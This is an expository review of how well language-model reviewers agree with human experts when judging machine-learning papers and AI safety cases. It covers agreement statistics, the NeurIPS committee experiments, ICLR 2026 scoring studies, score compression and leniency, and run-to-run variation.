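# How reliable AI systems are as judges of research quality and of safety cases

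## How agreement between an AI reviewer and human experts is measured

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools such as file access and web search, that scores, ranks or criticises a piece of research or a safety argument. Interest in these systems has grown with the load on peer review, in which experts judge papers before journals and conferences publish them. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 15,671 submissions in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. It also cites estimates that language models have a part in 17–21% of reviews at recent leading conferences. The same models can read a research proposal, or a developer's argument that its AI system is safe to release. Whether anyone should act on their output depends on how well it matches the judgement of competent people, which is hard to measure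 because competent people do not agree very well with one another.

### What an AI reviewer reads and writes

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers access to each paper's main text, supplementary files, figures and source code, and told them to return at most five criticisms, each with a claim and the evidence for it. In one example, the AI reviewer objected that a paper on simulating molecules solves a matrix equation without protecting against nearly singular matrices, which can make the solver fail. It cited a sentence from the manuscript, the line of submitted code that calls the solver, and a warning in the solver's documentation.

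Other designs return a number, such as a rating from 1 to 9, or a ranking. In *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers, a language model compares two papers at a time, up to 20,000 times. Glicko-2, a rating method from chess, then turns the wins and losses into a ranking. A cut-off (the score or rank at which an item passes) converts the ranking into decisions, with the top quarter counted as "accept".

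A safety case is an older instrument, familiar from nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has four components:

- The scope fixes which system the case covers and under what conditions, for example a model that anyone with a free account can reach online.
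- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. The example in the paper is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. In the same example they run that the model lacks, one by one, the capabilities it would need to do such harm.
- The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside testers, expert consultations and the like.

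The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator makes the decision, assuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics quoted by Buhl and colleagues object that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to review well.

An AI reviewer helping to examine safety cases must judge correctly whether each one meets a threshold. Safety cases do not compete for limited places as conference papers do, so fifty could all deserve to pass, or none. The reviewer can make a false accept (passing a case that should fail) or a false reject (failing one that should pass). The choice of measure matters because some popular measures of agreement do not account for thresholds.

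### The measures, with small examples

Suppose experts rank five papers A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and an AI reviewer ranks them C, A, B, D, E. Five papers make ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on every pair except A and C, and B and C. The AI reviewer's accuracy on pairs is therefore 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Spearman's rank correlation is calculated from how many places each paper moves between the rankings. The papers move 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0 places, and the squares of these numbers add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Pearson's correlation, r, uses scores instead of ranks. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, an r of 0.6 corresponds to about 70% accuracy on pairs.

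Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured accuracy on pairs at scale. They asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers, paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and counted an automated judge as correct when it ordered the pair the same way. One judge, built on OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research model, got 43% of pairs right on novelty, 41% on feasibility and 55% on probability of being true. Across the whole sample, none of the AI judges they prompted, all 2025 models, correlated with the scientists above 0.35 on any dimension. One cause was score compression, the use of a narrower part of the scale than the experts use. The judges' ratings bunched in the upper middle, which made pairs hard to order. A small model that the team trained on the scientists'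 ratings reached 62–69% in biology and social science, so the failure was not inherent to language models.

For accept-or-reject decisions the obvious measure is the share on which AI and experts agree, and it misleads badly when most items fail. If experts accept 25 papers of 100, a reviewer that rejects everything agrees with them on 75. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two unrelated reviewers with the same acceptance rates would reach by luck, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over luck:

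kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. If experts accept 25 of 100 papers, an AI reviewer that rejects all 100 agrees with them on 75, but its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 75%. A reviewer that accepts 25 papers, including 15 that the experts accepted, agrees with them on 80. Its chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The two reviewers' raw agreement rates differ by only five percentage points.

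The intraclass correlation does a similar job for numerical scores. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest coming from differences between raters and noise. If experts give three papers 2, 5 and 8 and an AI reviewer gives them 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation, the rank correlation and the accuracy on pairs are all 1. The intraclass correlation is about 0.62 in the version that measures whether the scores match, not just their order. If the pass mark is 6, the experts pass one paper and the AI reviewer passes two. The extra pass is harmless when picking the best paper, but if the items were safety cases, it would be a false accept despite the perfect rank correlation.

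None of these measures fits a list of criticisms, which is usually scored by recall, the share of a paper's real flaws that the reviewer found. Recall is hard to calculate because nobody can observe how many flaws a paper truly has, as Phan and colleagues point out. They therefore pool the criticisms of human and AI reviewers, use a language model to discard the invalid ones, and treat the rest as the reference. By this measure, human reviewers found about 31% of the critical flaws. Mistakes by the filtering model can affect this figure, and flaws that every reviewer missed are not counted. Still, recall reflects which problems a reviewer found, which verdicts don't show. Kim and colleagues stress that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems.

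### Repeating a score, agreeing with experts, being right

An AI reviewer's consistency across runs, its agreement with experts, and its correctness about the paper are easily confused. A reviewer can give a paper the same score when rerun and still disagree with experts, and it can agree with experts and still be wrong.

*APRES* is a good case to think with. It ran its ranking procedure with four models from OpenAI and Google, turned each ranking into decisions, and compared the decisions with one another. Reruns of the same model, and pairs of models from the same company, disagreed less often than human committees do. Some pairs from different companies, however, disagreed more often than random decisions would have. The paper concludes that the procedure offers a "more reliable and less random signal of paper quality", and the second half of that phrase does not follow. If two reviewers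 are each very stable and still disagree with each other more than coin-tossers would, at least one of them is stably tracking something other than quality. (The same paper does show separately that a higher AI rating goes with a better conference outcome, which is evidence of agreement.)

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, note that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent but still wrong. They add that, since some decisions will be mistaken, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a consistent error excludes the same kind of paper every time. This matters for AI reviewers because one model can review every submission to a conference, and its systematic errors then apply to all of them.

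Checking whether a reviewer is right requires an outside measure, and those available for research quality, most commonly citations, are poor. *Cortes and Lawrence* found practically no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and the papers' later citations, and a weak one (0.22) for rejected papers. In *APRES*, predicting citations from human review scores was barely better than guessing the average for every paper. This is probably both because reviewers judge poorly and because citations measure fashion and timing as much as merit. A safety case concerns an actual risk, but nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million yearly probability for long enough to check it. Most studies therefore use agreement with experts instead, and the meaning of any such figure depends on how well the experts agree among themselves.

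### The human baseline

The human baseline is how often human experts agree with one another on the same items. The best evidence for it comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calls them the only direct measurements of whether a different set of reviewers would reach the same decision on a paper. Proposals to redesign peer review, such as *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), still start from these experiments.

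Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 programme chairs, sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger repeat from 2021. They copied a random tenth of the papers, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for them, and split those reviewers between the copies. The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed, but the papers' authors did and answered each set of reviews separately.

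| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Share of all decisions that differ | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Kappa, worked out from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

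In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers they both reviewed, or 23.0%. This rate is low because the denominator includes 580 papers that both committees rejected. The committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, and 203 of those 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, were for papers the other committee rejected. An author who has just submitted a paper cares about the 23.0% figure, but someone who reads the accepted papers, or means to act on a list of selected items, should care about the 50.6%.

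Committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed more, but not vastly more, differing on 35.1% of decisions and rejecting about 77% of each other's choices. The 2014 figure is quite uncertain because it rests on about 40 acceptances per committee; *Cortes and Lawrence* put the plausible range at 38% to 64%. The 23.0% for 2021 slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews. Huang excludes these papers and gets 26.6%, with kappa falling to 0.31.

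Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the committees had differed. Respondents described the paper as borderline in 48% of answers and stood by the committee's decision in 45%. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% when decisions that a committee had marked as movable up or down are treated as compatible, so a good part of it concerns papers near the cut-off. But the two committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers, and in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed.

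The committees also agreed little about which papers were best. If the conference had accepted only the papers that a committee chose for a talk or a spotlight (its mark of special distinction), one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. Their decisions would have differed on only 48 of 882 papers (5.4%), but kappa would have been about 0.08. Agreement was similarly low on flags for ethical problems, perhaps the nearest thing in these data to a safety judgement. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with 3 in common.

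A fair test of an AI reviewer is whether it agrees with a committee about as well as a second committee would, since even a second committee cannot reproduce the first one's list of accepted papers. At NeurIPS, that level of agreement is half of the accepted papers, a kappa near 0.34 and a correlation near 0.59.

Single reviewers have to be compared with single reviewers, and committees with committees. A committee in 2021 usually meant four reviewers, a discussion and an area chair who recommended the decision. Single reviewers agree with each other less than committees do. Over 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that if one reviewer scored paper X above paper Y, a reviewer drawn from the others agreed on the order 61.0% of the time. The two papers usually had different reviewers, some harsher than others, so agreement between two people who read both papers should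 be somewhat higher. Agreement may differ in other fields. For instance, AI safety researchers who compared research proposals showed low agreement at first.

An AI reviewer can also exceed the human baseline, which is the correlation between two committees, just by being less noisy. This can happen if each committee's average score is the sum of an opinion that all competent committees would share and some noise peculiar to that committee. If two committees correlate at 0.59, the shared opinion makes up 59% of the variance, and an AI reviewer that reproduced it exactly would correlate with either committee at √0.59, or about 0.77. A correlation of 0.65 with a committee would therefore exceed the human baseline without showing that the AI reviewer has any insight the experts lack.

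*Cortes and Lawrence* fitted a model to individual reviewers' scores and divided the variance of a score into 1.28 units for the paper's shared quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and 1.27 for that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. With harshness removed, the intraclass correlation is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. They call this consistent with the 0.55 they measured between committees, which seems too quick, because 0.50 describes single reviewers and 0.55 describes averages over about three. Under the model, averaging three reviewers should raise the correlation to about 0.75. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers of the same paper see each other's comments and converge, so some of their agreement reflects conformity rather than information about the paper. Huang gives the same explanation for why a model fitted to public scores can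 overstate how consistent committees are. The human baseline should therefore come from people who worked independently.

### Why agreement drops inside a band

Studies of AI reviewers often report agreement separately for each quality band into which experts sorted the items, such as rejected, poster and oral in the ICLR 2026 data. Agreement within a band is nearly always lower than agreement overall. This doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewer cannot judge papers in that band, because some of the drop occurs simply because papers in the same band are closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

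The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Put the expert score x and the AI score y on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be jointly normal with correlation r. Then y equals r times x plus independent noise of variance 1 − r². Now keep only the items in one band of expert scores, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of x inside the band divided by its spread overall. Inside the band x has variance u². The AI score has variance r²u² + 1 − r², since the noise is as large as before, and the covariance of the two is ru². Divide the covariance by the two standard deviations:

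correlation inside the band = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a normal distribution cut into thirds, u is about 0.53 in the top and bottom thirds and 0.25 in the middle third, where scores are closest together. An AI reviewer with an overall correlation of 0.6 should therefore have a correlation of only about 0.37 within the top third and 0.18 within the middle third.

| Overall correlation | Expected in the top or bottom third | Expected in the middle third |
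|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

By construction, this reviewer has the same noise for every paper, so it is equally good everywhere. Its correlation is weak in the middle because the band is narrow, and a second human committee's would be lower there for the same reason. At the NeurIPS 2021 correlation of 0.59, the formula gives the reviewer 0.36 in the top third and 0.18 in the middle. To support a claim that an AI reviewer breaks down on middling papers, a study therefore has to show a correlation clearly below the expected one, or below what human experts manage in the same band. That takes a lot of data, since a study needs around 240 papers in the middle third alone just to tell 0.18 from zero with reasonable confidence.

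Real bands are seldom exact thirds and real scores are unevenly distributed, so a careful study would measure u from its own data. Even as a rough guide, the formula can change how a result is interpreted. *Cortes and Lawrence* concluded from their citation figures (0.05 for accepted papers, 0.22 for rejected ones) that reviewers are good at spotting poor papers and poor at spotting good ones. But the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, a much narrower band than the other three quarters. If a single relationship between scores and citations held across the whole range and produced the 0.22 among rejected papers, the formula would predict about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower than that by a little under two standard errors. On that assumption, the narrower band explains less than half of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05. The rest may reflect a real weakness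 in how reviewers judge the top papers, but there are too few data to rule out chance.

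## Rejected, poster and oral papers at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the large machine learning conferences. It keeps reviews and scores online for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers often use its data to test AI reviewers. Its decisions sort papers by quality into rejected papers, poster papers (presented at a stand in a hall) and a small number of oral papers (presented as talks).

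Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three AI reviewers against these levels. They started from 13,718 submissions to the 2026 conference: 8,366 rejected papers, 5,128 posters and 224 orals. They matched each oral paper with a poster and a rejected paper whose abstracts covered similar topics, so that a model's preference for a fashionable topic could not be mistaken for a judgement of quality, and kept 100 papers per level. After removing any sign of the decision from the files, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 review every paper once, with the same prompt and no web access. All three models' training data ended before the submission period. The experiment cost about $300.

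The models had to choose a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A 4 means "marginally below the acceptance threshold" and a 6 means "marginally above" it. The human score for a paper is the average over its reviewers, so it can be a value such as 5.33.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral | Adjusted p, poster against oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 0.000000003 |
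| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.809 |

All three models gave posters and orals higher scores than rejected papers, with p-values of about 0.001 or less after adjustment for the three comparisons made per reviewer. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two levels did not really differ. None of the models gave orals detectably higher scores than posters, whereas human scores separated all three levels.

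### Cut-offs and ceilings

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the typical rejected paper just below the cut-off and the typical accepted paper just above it. Their scores for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the human scores. Gemini gave higher scores at every level. Its median score for rejected papers was 6, so at least half of them would have passed on Gemini's score.

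Changing the pass mark would fix much of this. Gemini gave an 8 to only 16 rejected papers, while at least half of the accepted papers got an 8 or more, so a pass mark of 8 would keep out most of the rejected papers. But someone has to find the right pass mark for that model using papers with known outcomes.

Adjusting the cut-off does not help to separate posters from orals, because papers with the same score stay tied wherever it lies. These ties result from score compression. Human reviewers used the whole scale from 0 to 10, but none of the models ever gave a 0 or a 10. Gemini's median poster got an 8, the highest score it gave any paper. This ceiling left no room to rate an outstanding paper higher. The other two models typically gave posters a 6, which left room for higher scores, but they did not use it enough to separate the orals.

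The published test statistics can't be relied on to show how large the gap between accepted and rejected papers was. The paper reports a Mann–Whitney U for each reviewer, which counts how often a paper from one group outscores a paper from the other. With 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, U should be near 10,000 if the groups do not differ, and further from it the more they do. The human value, 4,580, is the closest of the four to 10,000 but has the smallest p-value. The reported values would fit groups of about 100 and 50. If the tests used only half the sample, the comparison of posters with orals rests on about 50 papers per level instead of 100.

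### The missing difference between posters and orals

A non-significant result is weak evidence that two groups are the same. With 100 papers per group, a test of this kind has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 50 per group, the difference has to be nearly 0.6 for the same chance. So the models may well give orals slightly higher scores than posters, even if the test doesn't detect it.

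The models should have separated orals from posters more clearly than they did. An AI reviewer normally agrees less with experts when papers are close in quality, but orals and posters at ICLR are far apart. Orals made up only 1.6% of the submissions in the study's pool. If the conference had given talks to its highest-scoring papers, and scores followed a normal distribution, the average oral would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average poster, and the average poster about as far above the average rejected paper. An AI reviewer whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.4 would preserve four tenths of each gap, or about 0.6 standard deviations, so it should separate posters from orals about as easily as it separates rejected papers from posters. The human medians also show similar gaps, with 1.33 points between rejected papers and posters and 1.17 between posters and orals.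 The models reproduced the first gap but not the second, which suggests that their scores flatten out towards the top.

However, this comparison favors the human reviewers. The people who chose the oral papers saw the reviewers' scores, so those scores helped produce the decisions they are being used to predict. An independent second panel might be much worse at separating rejected, poster and oral papers, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved special distinction. The comparison is also between an average over about four people and a single AI run on a coarse scale.

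Midway through the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions, and reports of collusion attempts and threats followed (ICLR, 2026). *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the organisers then reset all reviews to their state at the start of the discussion. The public scores therefore predate the discussion among reviewers, which is an advantage for a human baseline because discussion brings scores closer together.

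Also, some of the "human" reviews are AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a commercial detector on all of the roughly 70,000 reviews. Pangram sells the detector, so the estimate deserves some caution. If it is right and AI-generated reviews are spread evenly over papers, around 60% of papers have at least one in their human average. Such reviews would make AI and human scores look more alike than they are, and would make the human scores separate rejected, poster and oral papers less clearly.

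Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez note that which papers get talks depends on the number of slots and on what a conference wants to promote. They interpret their result for oral papers as a mismatch with the conference's decisions, not as proof that the models fail to recognise excellence.

Their analysis of the written criticisms may help explain the mismatch. They grouped the weaknesses that humans and models identified into 14 themes, such as poor writing, limited novelty and small-scale experiments. The models more often criticized missing comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one should beat, while humans more often criticized computing costs. A reviewer can ask for another baseline in almost any paper, good or bad, so a model that relies on this criticism will tend to give solid posters and outstanding orals similar scores. This is a conjecture, since the study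 did not test whether the criticisms affected the scores.

### Studies that find the failure among weaker papers

Earlier experiments found nearly the opposite pattern. AI reviewers scored strong papers much as humans did, but were far too generous to weak ones. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. For each possible score, they gave the model a reference paper that had received that score from all of its human reviewers, and told the model to award the score only to papers better than the reference.

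The model gave the ICLR papers an average score of 6.86, while humans gave them 5.70. The model scored papers 2.48 points higher than humans did when the human average was 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5. The model and humans agreed more on reinforcement learning and applications than on theory, optimisation and the social aspects of machine learning.

In the most quoted result, Zhu and colleagues applied a pass mark of 5.0 to the model's scores, and 479 of 500 rejected papers passed. About 95% of accepted posters had exceeded that mark on human scores. The result overstates the problem somewhat. ICLR allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 that year, so a paper failed only if the model gave it a 1 or a 3, and reviewers who meant to reject a paper often gave it a 5. A cut-off between 5 and 6 would be fairer, but the model would still pass too many rejected papers. In the paper's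 comparison of prompts, 82% of GPT-5-mini's scores under these instructions were 6 or 8, although about half of the ICLR papers in the sample had been rejected.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found even less discrimination between stronger and weaker papers. They mainly studied whether reviewers who use AI favour papers written with AI, but they also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write complete reviews of 540 papers from ICLR 2025. They measured each paper's quality by the score from one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the human average. GPT-4o's average score stayed between 6 and 7 at every quality level, while the human average rose with quality. For papers written by people, GPT-4o's scores exceeded human scores by 1.62 points across all submissions but by only 0.71 across accepted ones.

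People who wrote reviews with AI help did better than the model alone. Sharma and colleagues identified AI-assisted reviews by their vocabulary. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer had scored 3 or lower, these reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted reviews did. There was no such gap for better papers. Where the set-aside score was 5, just below the cut-off, unassisted reviews matched the conference's eventual decision 75.0% of the time and AI-assisted ones 69.5%. At a score of 8, the figures were 78.8% and 79.2%. Of the AI-assisted reviews in the 5 group that disagreed with the conference's decision, 91.6% recommended accepting a paper that was rejected. The equivalent error in a safety review would be accepting a safety case that should be rejected.

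### Reviews whose text does not follow the decision

Phan and colleagues used PRISM, their benchmark of review quality, to check whether the text of AI reviews differs between good and bad papers. PRISM covers 600 papers from ICLR 2026 and two other conferences, 404 of them accepted, and compares human reviewers with five automated systems published in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to measure how well each review supports its claims, whether earlier literature supports its remarks on novelty, how many flaws it finds and how constructive it is.

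Some systems beat the human reviewers on individual measures. Reviewer2, which works out what a review should cover before writing it, found 64% of critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31%. DeepReview, which imitates an expert's step-by-step reasoning, found 35%, and the other three systems found between 20% and 25%.

Human reviewers scored about five percentage points higher on critical flaws for rejected papers than for accepted ones, and their reviews also differed on three other measures. The only significant difference among the five AI systems was that DeepReview was slightly better at putting serious problems first when it reviewed accepted papers. Phan and colleagues call the systems "evaluatively invariant scanners" that apply the same standard to every paper.

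This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the figure for flaws is recall, as elsewhere in the benchmark, it is the share of a paper's flaws that the reviewer finds, not the number. A reviewer that always finds half of the flaws would list two problems in a paper that has four and five in a paper that has ten, with a recall of 50% for both. Recall can therefore be constant even if reviews differ sharply between good and bad papers.

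Recall of critical flaws also varied about twice as much from paper to paper for the automated systems as for the humans. Judging by the reported spreads, a five-point gap, which was highly significant for humans, would have just missed significance for a typical automated system. The distinction between critical and minor flaws is also unreliable. When 15 senior researchers rechecked the measuring model's work on 25 papers, agreement on severity had a kappa of only 0.33. PRISM shows that humans write harsher reviews of papers that their conference then rejects, but those reviews contributed to the rejection.

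### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the score studies disappears once we separate how close AI scores are to human scores from how well they rank papers. A program that gave every paper a 7 would score far above humans on papers they rate 3 and very close to them on papers they rate 7. A study of score differences would therefore find inflation for low-rated papers and good alignment for high-rated ones, even though the program cannot rank any two papers. GPT-4o came close to behaving this way in the ICLR 2025 experiment.

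GPT-5-mini was not quite as bad, but its good alignment on strong papers partly has the same cause. It gave an 8 to 95 (57%) of the 168 ICLR papers that humans rated 6.0 on average, barely above the cut-off. Of the 91 papers that ICLR placed in its top 5%, the model scored 62 (68%) above 6.5, which on that scale means an 8 or better. A marginal paper was nearly as likely to get such a high score as one of the best. Zhu and colleagues' data therefore show the same weakness at the top that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found, although the average difference from human scores conceals it.

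The studies differ in how generous the AI reviewers were to weak papers, partly because they used different models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are larger and newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, gave rejected papers the same median score as human reviewers did. But not all newer models are strict, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was lenient on the same papers with the same prompt. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that three of six AI reviewers rated 96% to 99% of its 150 papers "weak accept" or higher. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

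Instructions can matter as much as the model. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on GPT-5-mini:

| Version of the prompt | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference papers supplied | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Model told to be tough | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

With a pass mark of 8, the same model would accept 66% of papers under one prompt and 7% under a tougher one. With a pass mark of 6, it would accept 97% and 80%, so even the tougher prompt would have been of little use for rejecting papers. The tougher prompt mostly shifted scores from 8 to 6 without spreading them out.

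The task a model is given can reverse its bias. Sharma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to act as an area chair, the senior reviewer who reads the reviews and recommends a decision. GPT-4o had been lenient as a reviewer, but as an area chair it was strict, accepting 44 of 230 papers where the conference had accepted 107. The conference had also accepted all 44. This is limited evidence for acting only on an AI's favourites, because GPT-4o was reading the human reviews and scores and only had to recognise the papers that the reviewers clearly liked.

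The studies also define quality differently. The 300-paper study used the conference's decision, which depends partly on luck and the number of places. Zhu and colleagues used both the decision and the average human score. Sharma and colleagues used a single human review. A single review is noisy, so sorting papers by it mixes some good papers with bad ones, which flattens the curve for every other reviewer. The same noise affects the other human reviews and GPT-4o's, so it is fair to compare the humans' rising curve with GPT-4o's flat one. The other human reviews are also the closest thing in these studies to an independent human baseline, but they aren't fully independent, because reviewers could see one another's comments before settling on a final score.

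The 300-paper study drew on submissions of which 39% had been accepted, compared with the official rate of 27.4%, probably because authors had withdrawn many weak papers after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the rejected group is stronger than it would be in a conference's full intake, and so harder to separate from the accepted papers. Three of the models still separated the two groups, which counts in their favour.

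A model may also have been trained on the reviews of the papers it judges. GPT-5-mini appeared in 2025, and the papers that Zhu and colleagues gave it had been public with their reviews since 2022 or 2023. They asked the model whether it knew each paper, which is a weak safeguard because a model cannot reliably report what it was trained on. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because of possible training exposure. The problem now extends to ICLR 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that recent models can identify who wrote already decided papers from their titles alone. Anyone repeating the 300-paper study on the same papers would first need to rule out that the model is recalling them from training.

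*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a scoring system on ICLR submissions and found that low scores were the most informative. Papers in the lowest-scoring fifth had a much higher rejection rate than average, and none was an oral. A one-paragraph prompt to the same model did almost as well as the full system. This result contradicts the older studies, in which weak papers got the same scores as good ones, but it fits the 300-paper study, where the models separated rejected papers from orals and had trouble only above the acceptance cut-off. Recent models seem better at identifying papers that are unlikely to succeed than at identifying the best ones.

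### Ten reviews of the same paper

Each model in the 300-paper study reviewed each paper once, so some scores might have been different if the model had reviewed the paper again. A University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang measured how often this happens. The details given here come from a news report, *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), rather than from the study itself. The study appeared on 14 October 2026 and covers nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

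The changes were small. Depending on the model, between 91.5% and 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs. Voss is too harsh in treating a change from 6 to 7 as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. Ten identical scores is a demanding test, because a reviewer that gives each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time will score only about 56.5% of papers the same way all ten times. Two runs of GPT-6 Sol agree about 90% of the time if the variation is spread evenly over papers, and about 78% of the time if it is concentrated in papers to which the model gives each of two scores equally often. Two human reviewers of the same paper agree much less often than that.

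The size of the score changes alone doesn't show how many verdicts changed. GPT-6 Sol never changed its score for 56.5% of papers, so at most 43.5% can have received scores on both sides of any cut-off. The true share is probably well below this, because a move from 7 to 8 changes nothing if the pass mark is 6. But it depends on the scale. On ICLR's 2023 scale, the only two scores one point apart were 5 and 6, and the cut-off ran between them, so every one-point change would have reversed the recommendation. On the 2026 scale, the smallest possible change is two points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the typical rejected paper a 4 and the typical poster a 6, the two scores on either side of the cut-off. When a reviewer's scores bunch there, even the smallest change can reverse its recommendation.

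Verdicts are even more fragile when a submission must meet every requirement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI judges to grade AI agents' attempts at open research problems. The judges checked many separate points, and an attempt passed a stage only if it passed every point in it. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single points, with 94.9% against 89.7% on one set of criteria and 92.7% against 87.6% on the other. It was much less consistent on the overall grade, where all four of its runs agreed for 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. One changed point can reverse the verdict on a submission that passes everything else, but it makes no difference if the submission already fails elsewhere. Astra's disagreements more often fell on submissions that were failing anyway. Its runs agreed perfectly on some of the later decisions, partly because they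 passed no submissions.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports the opposite case. When Jev, a model that costs about $1 for 2,700 reviews, reviewed the same paper twice, its ratings differed only 5% of the time. But it was among the most generous reviewers in the study and rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, so its ratings are useless for deciding what to accept.

Random variation between runs is the easier problem to fix, because anyone can run the model several times and take the average. Reviews in that study cost 5.8 cents each on average, so ten would cost about 58 cents. A better-designed system can also reduce the variation. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, the standard deviation between runs on the same paper was 0.7 points for the full system and 2.8 for the bare prompt. Averaging doesn't correct a misplaced pass mark or a ceiling at 8, because those errors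 are the same in every run. It also doesn't help when the model changes, because a pass mark that suits one version may not suit the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, which compared successive versions of models on the same papers, therefore recommends that anyone who deploys an AI reviewer fix the version and validate the pass mark.

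## Percentile ratings of economics papers at The Unjournal

The Unjournal is an open platform that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, but doesn't accept or reject them. Its evaluators, usually two per paper, estimate what percentage of the serious recent research in the same area is worse than the paper. This scale is much finer than that of ICLR's scores, which come in steps of two points and cover only machine learning. Evaluators give one percentile for overall quality and one for each of six narrower criteria, such as methods and relevance to global priorities. With each rating they state a 90% credible interval, the range they are 90% sure contains the right value.

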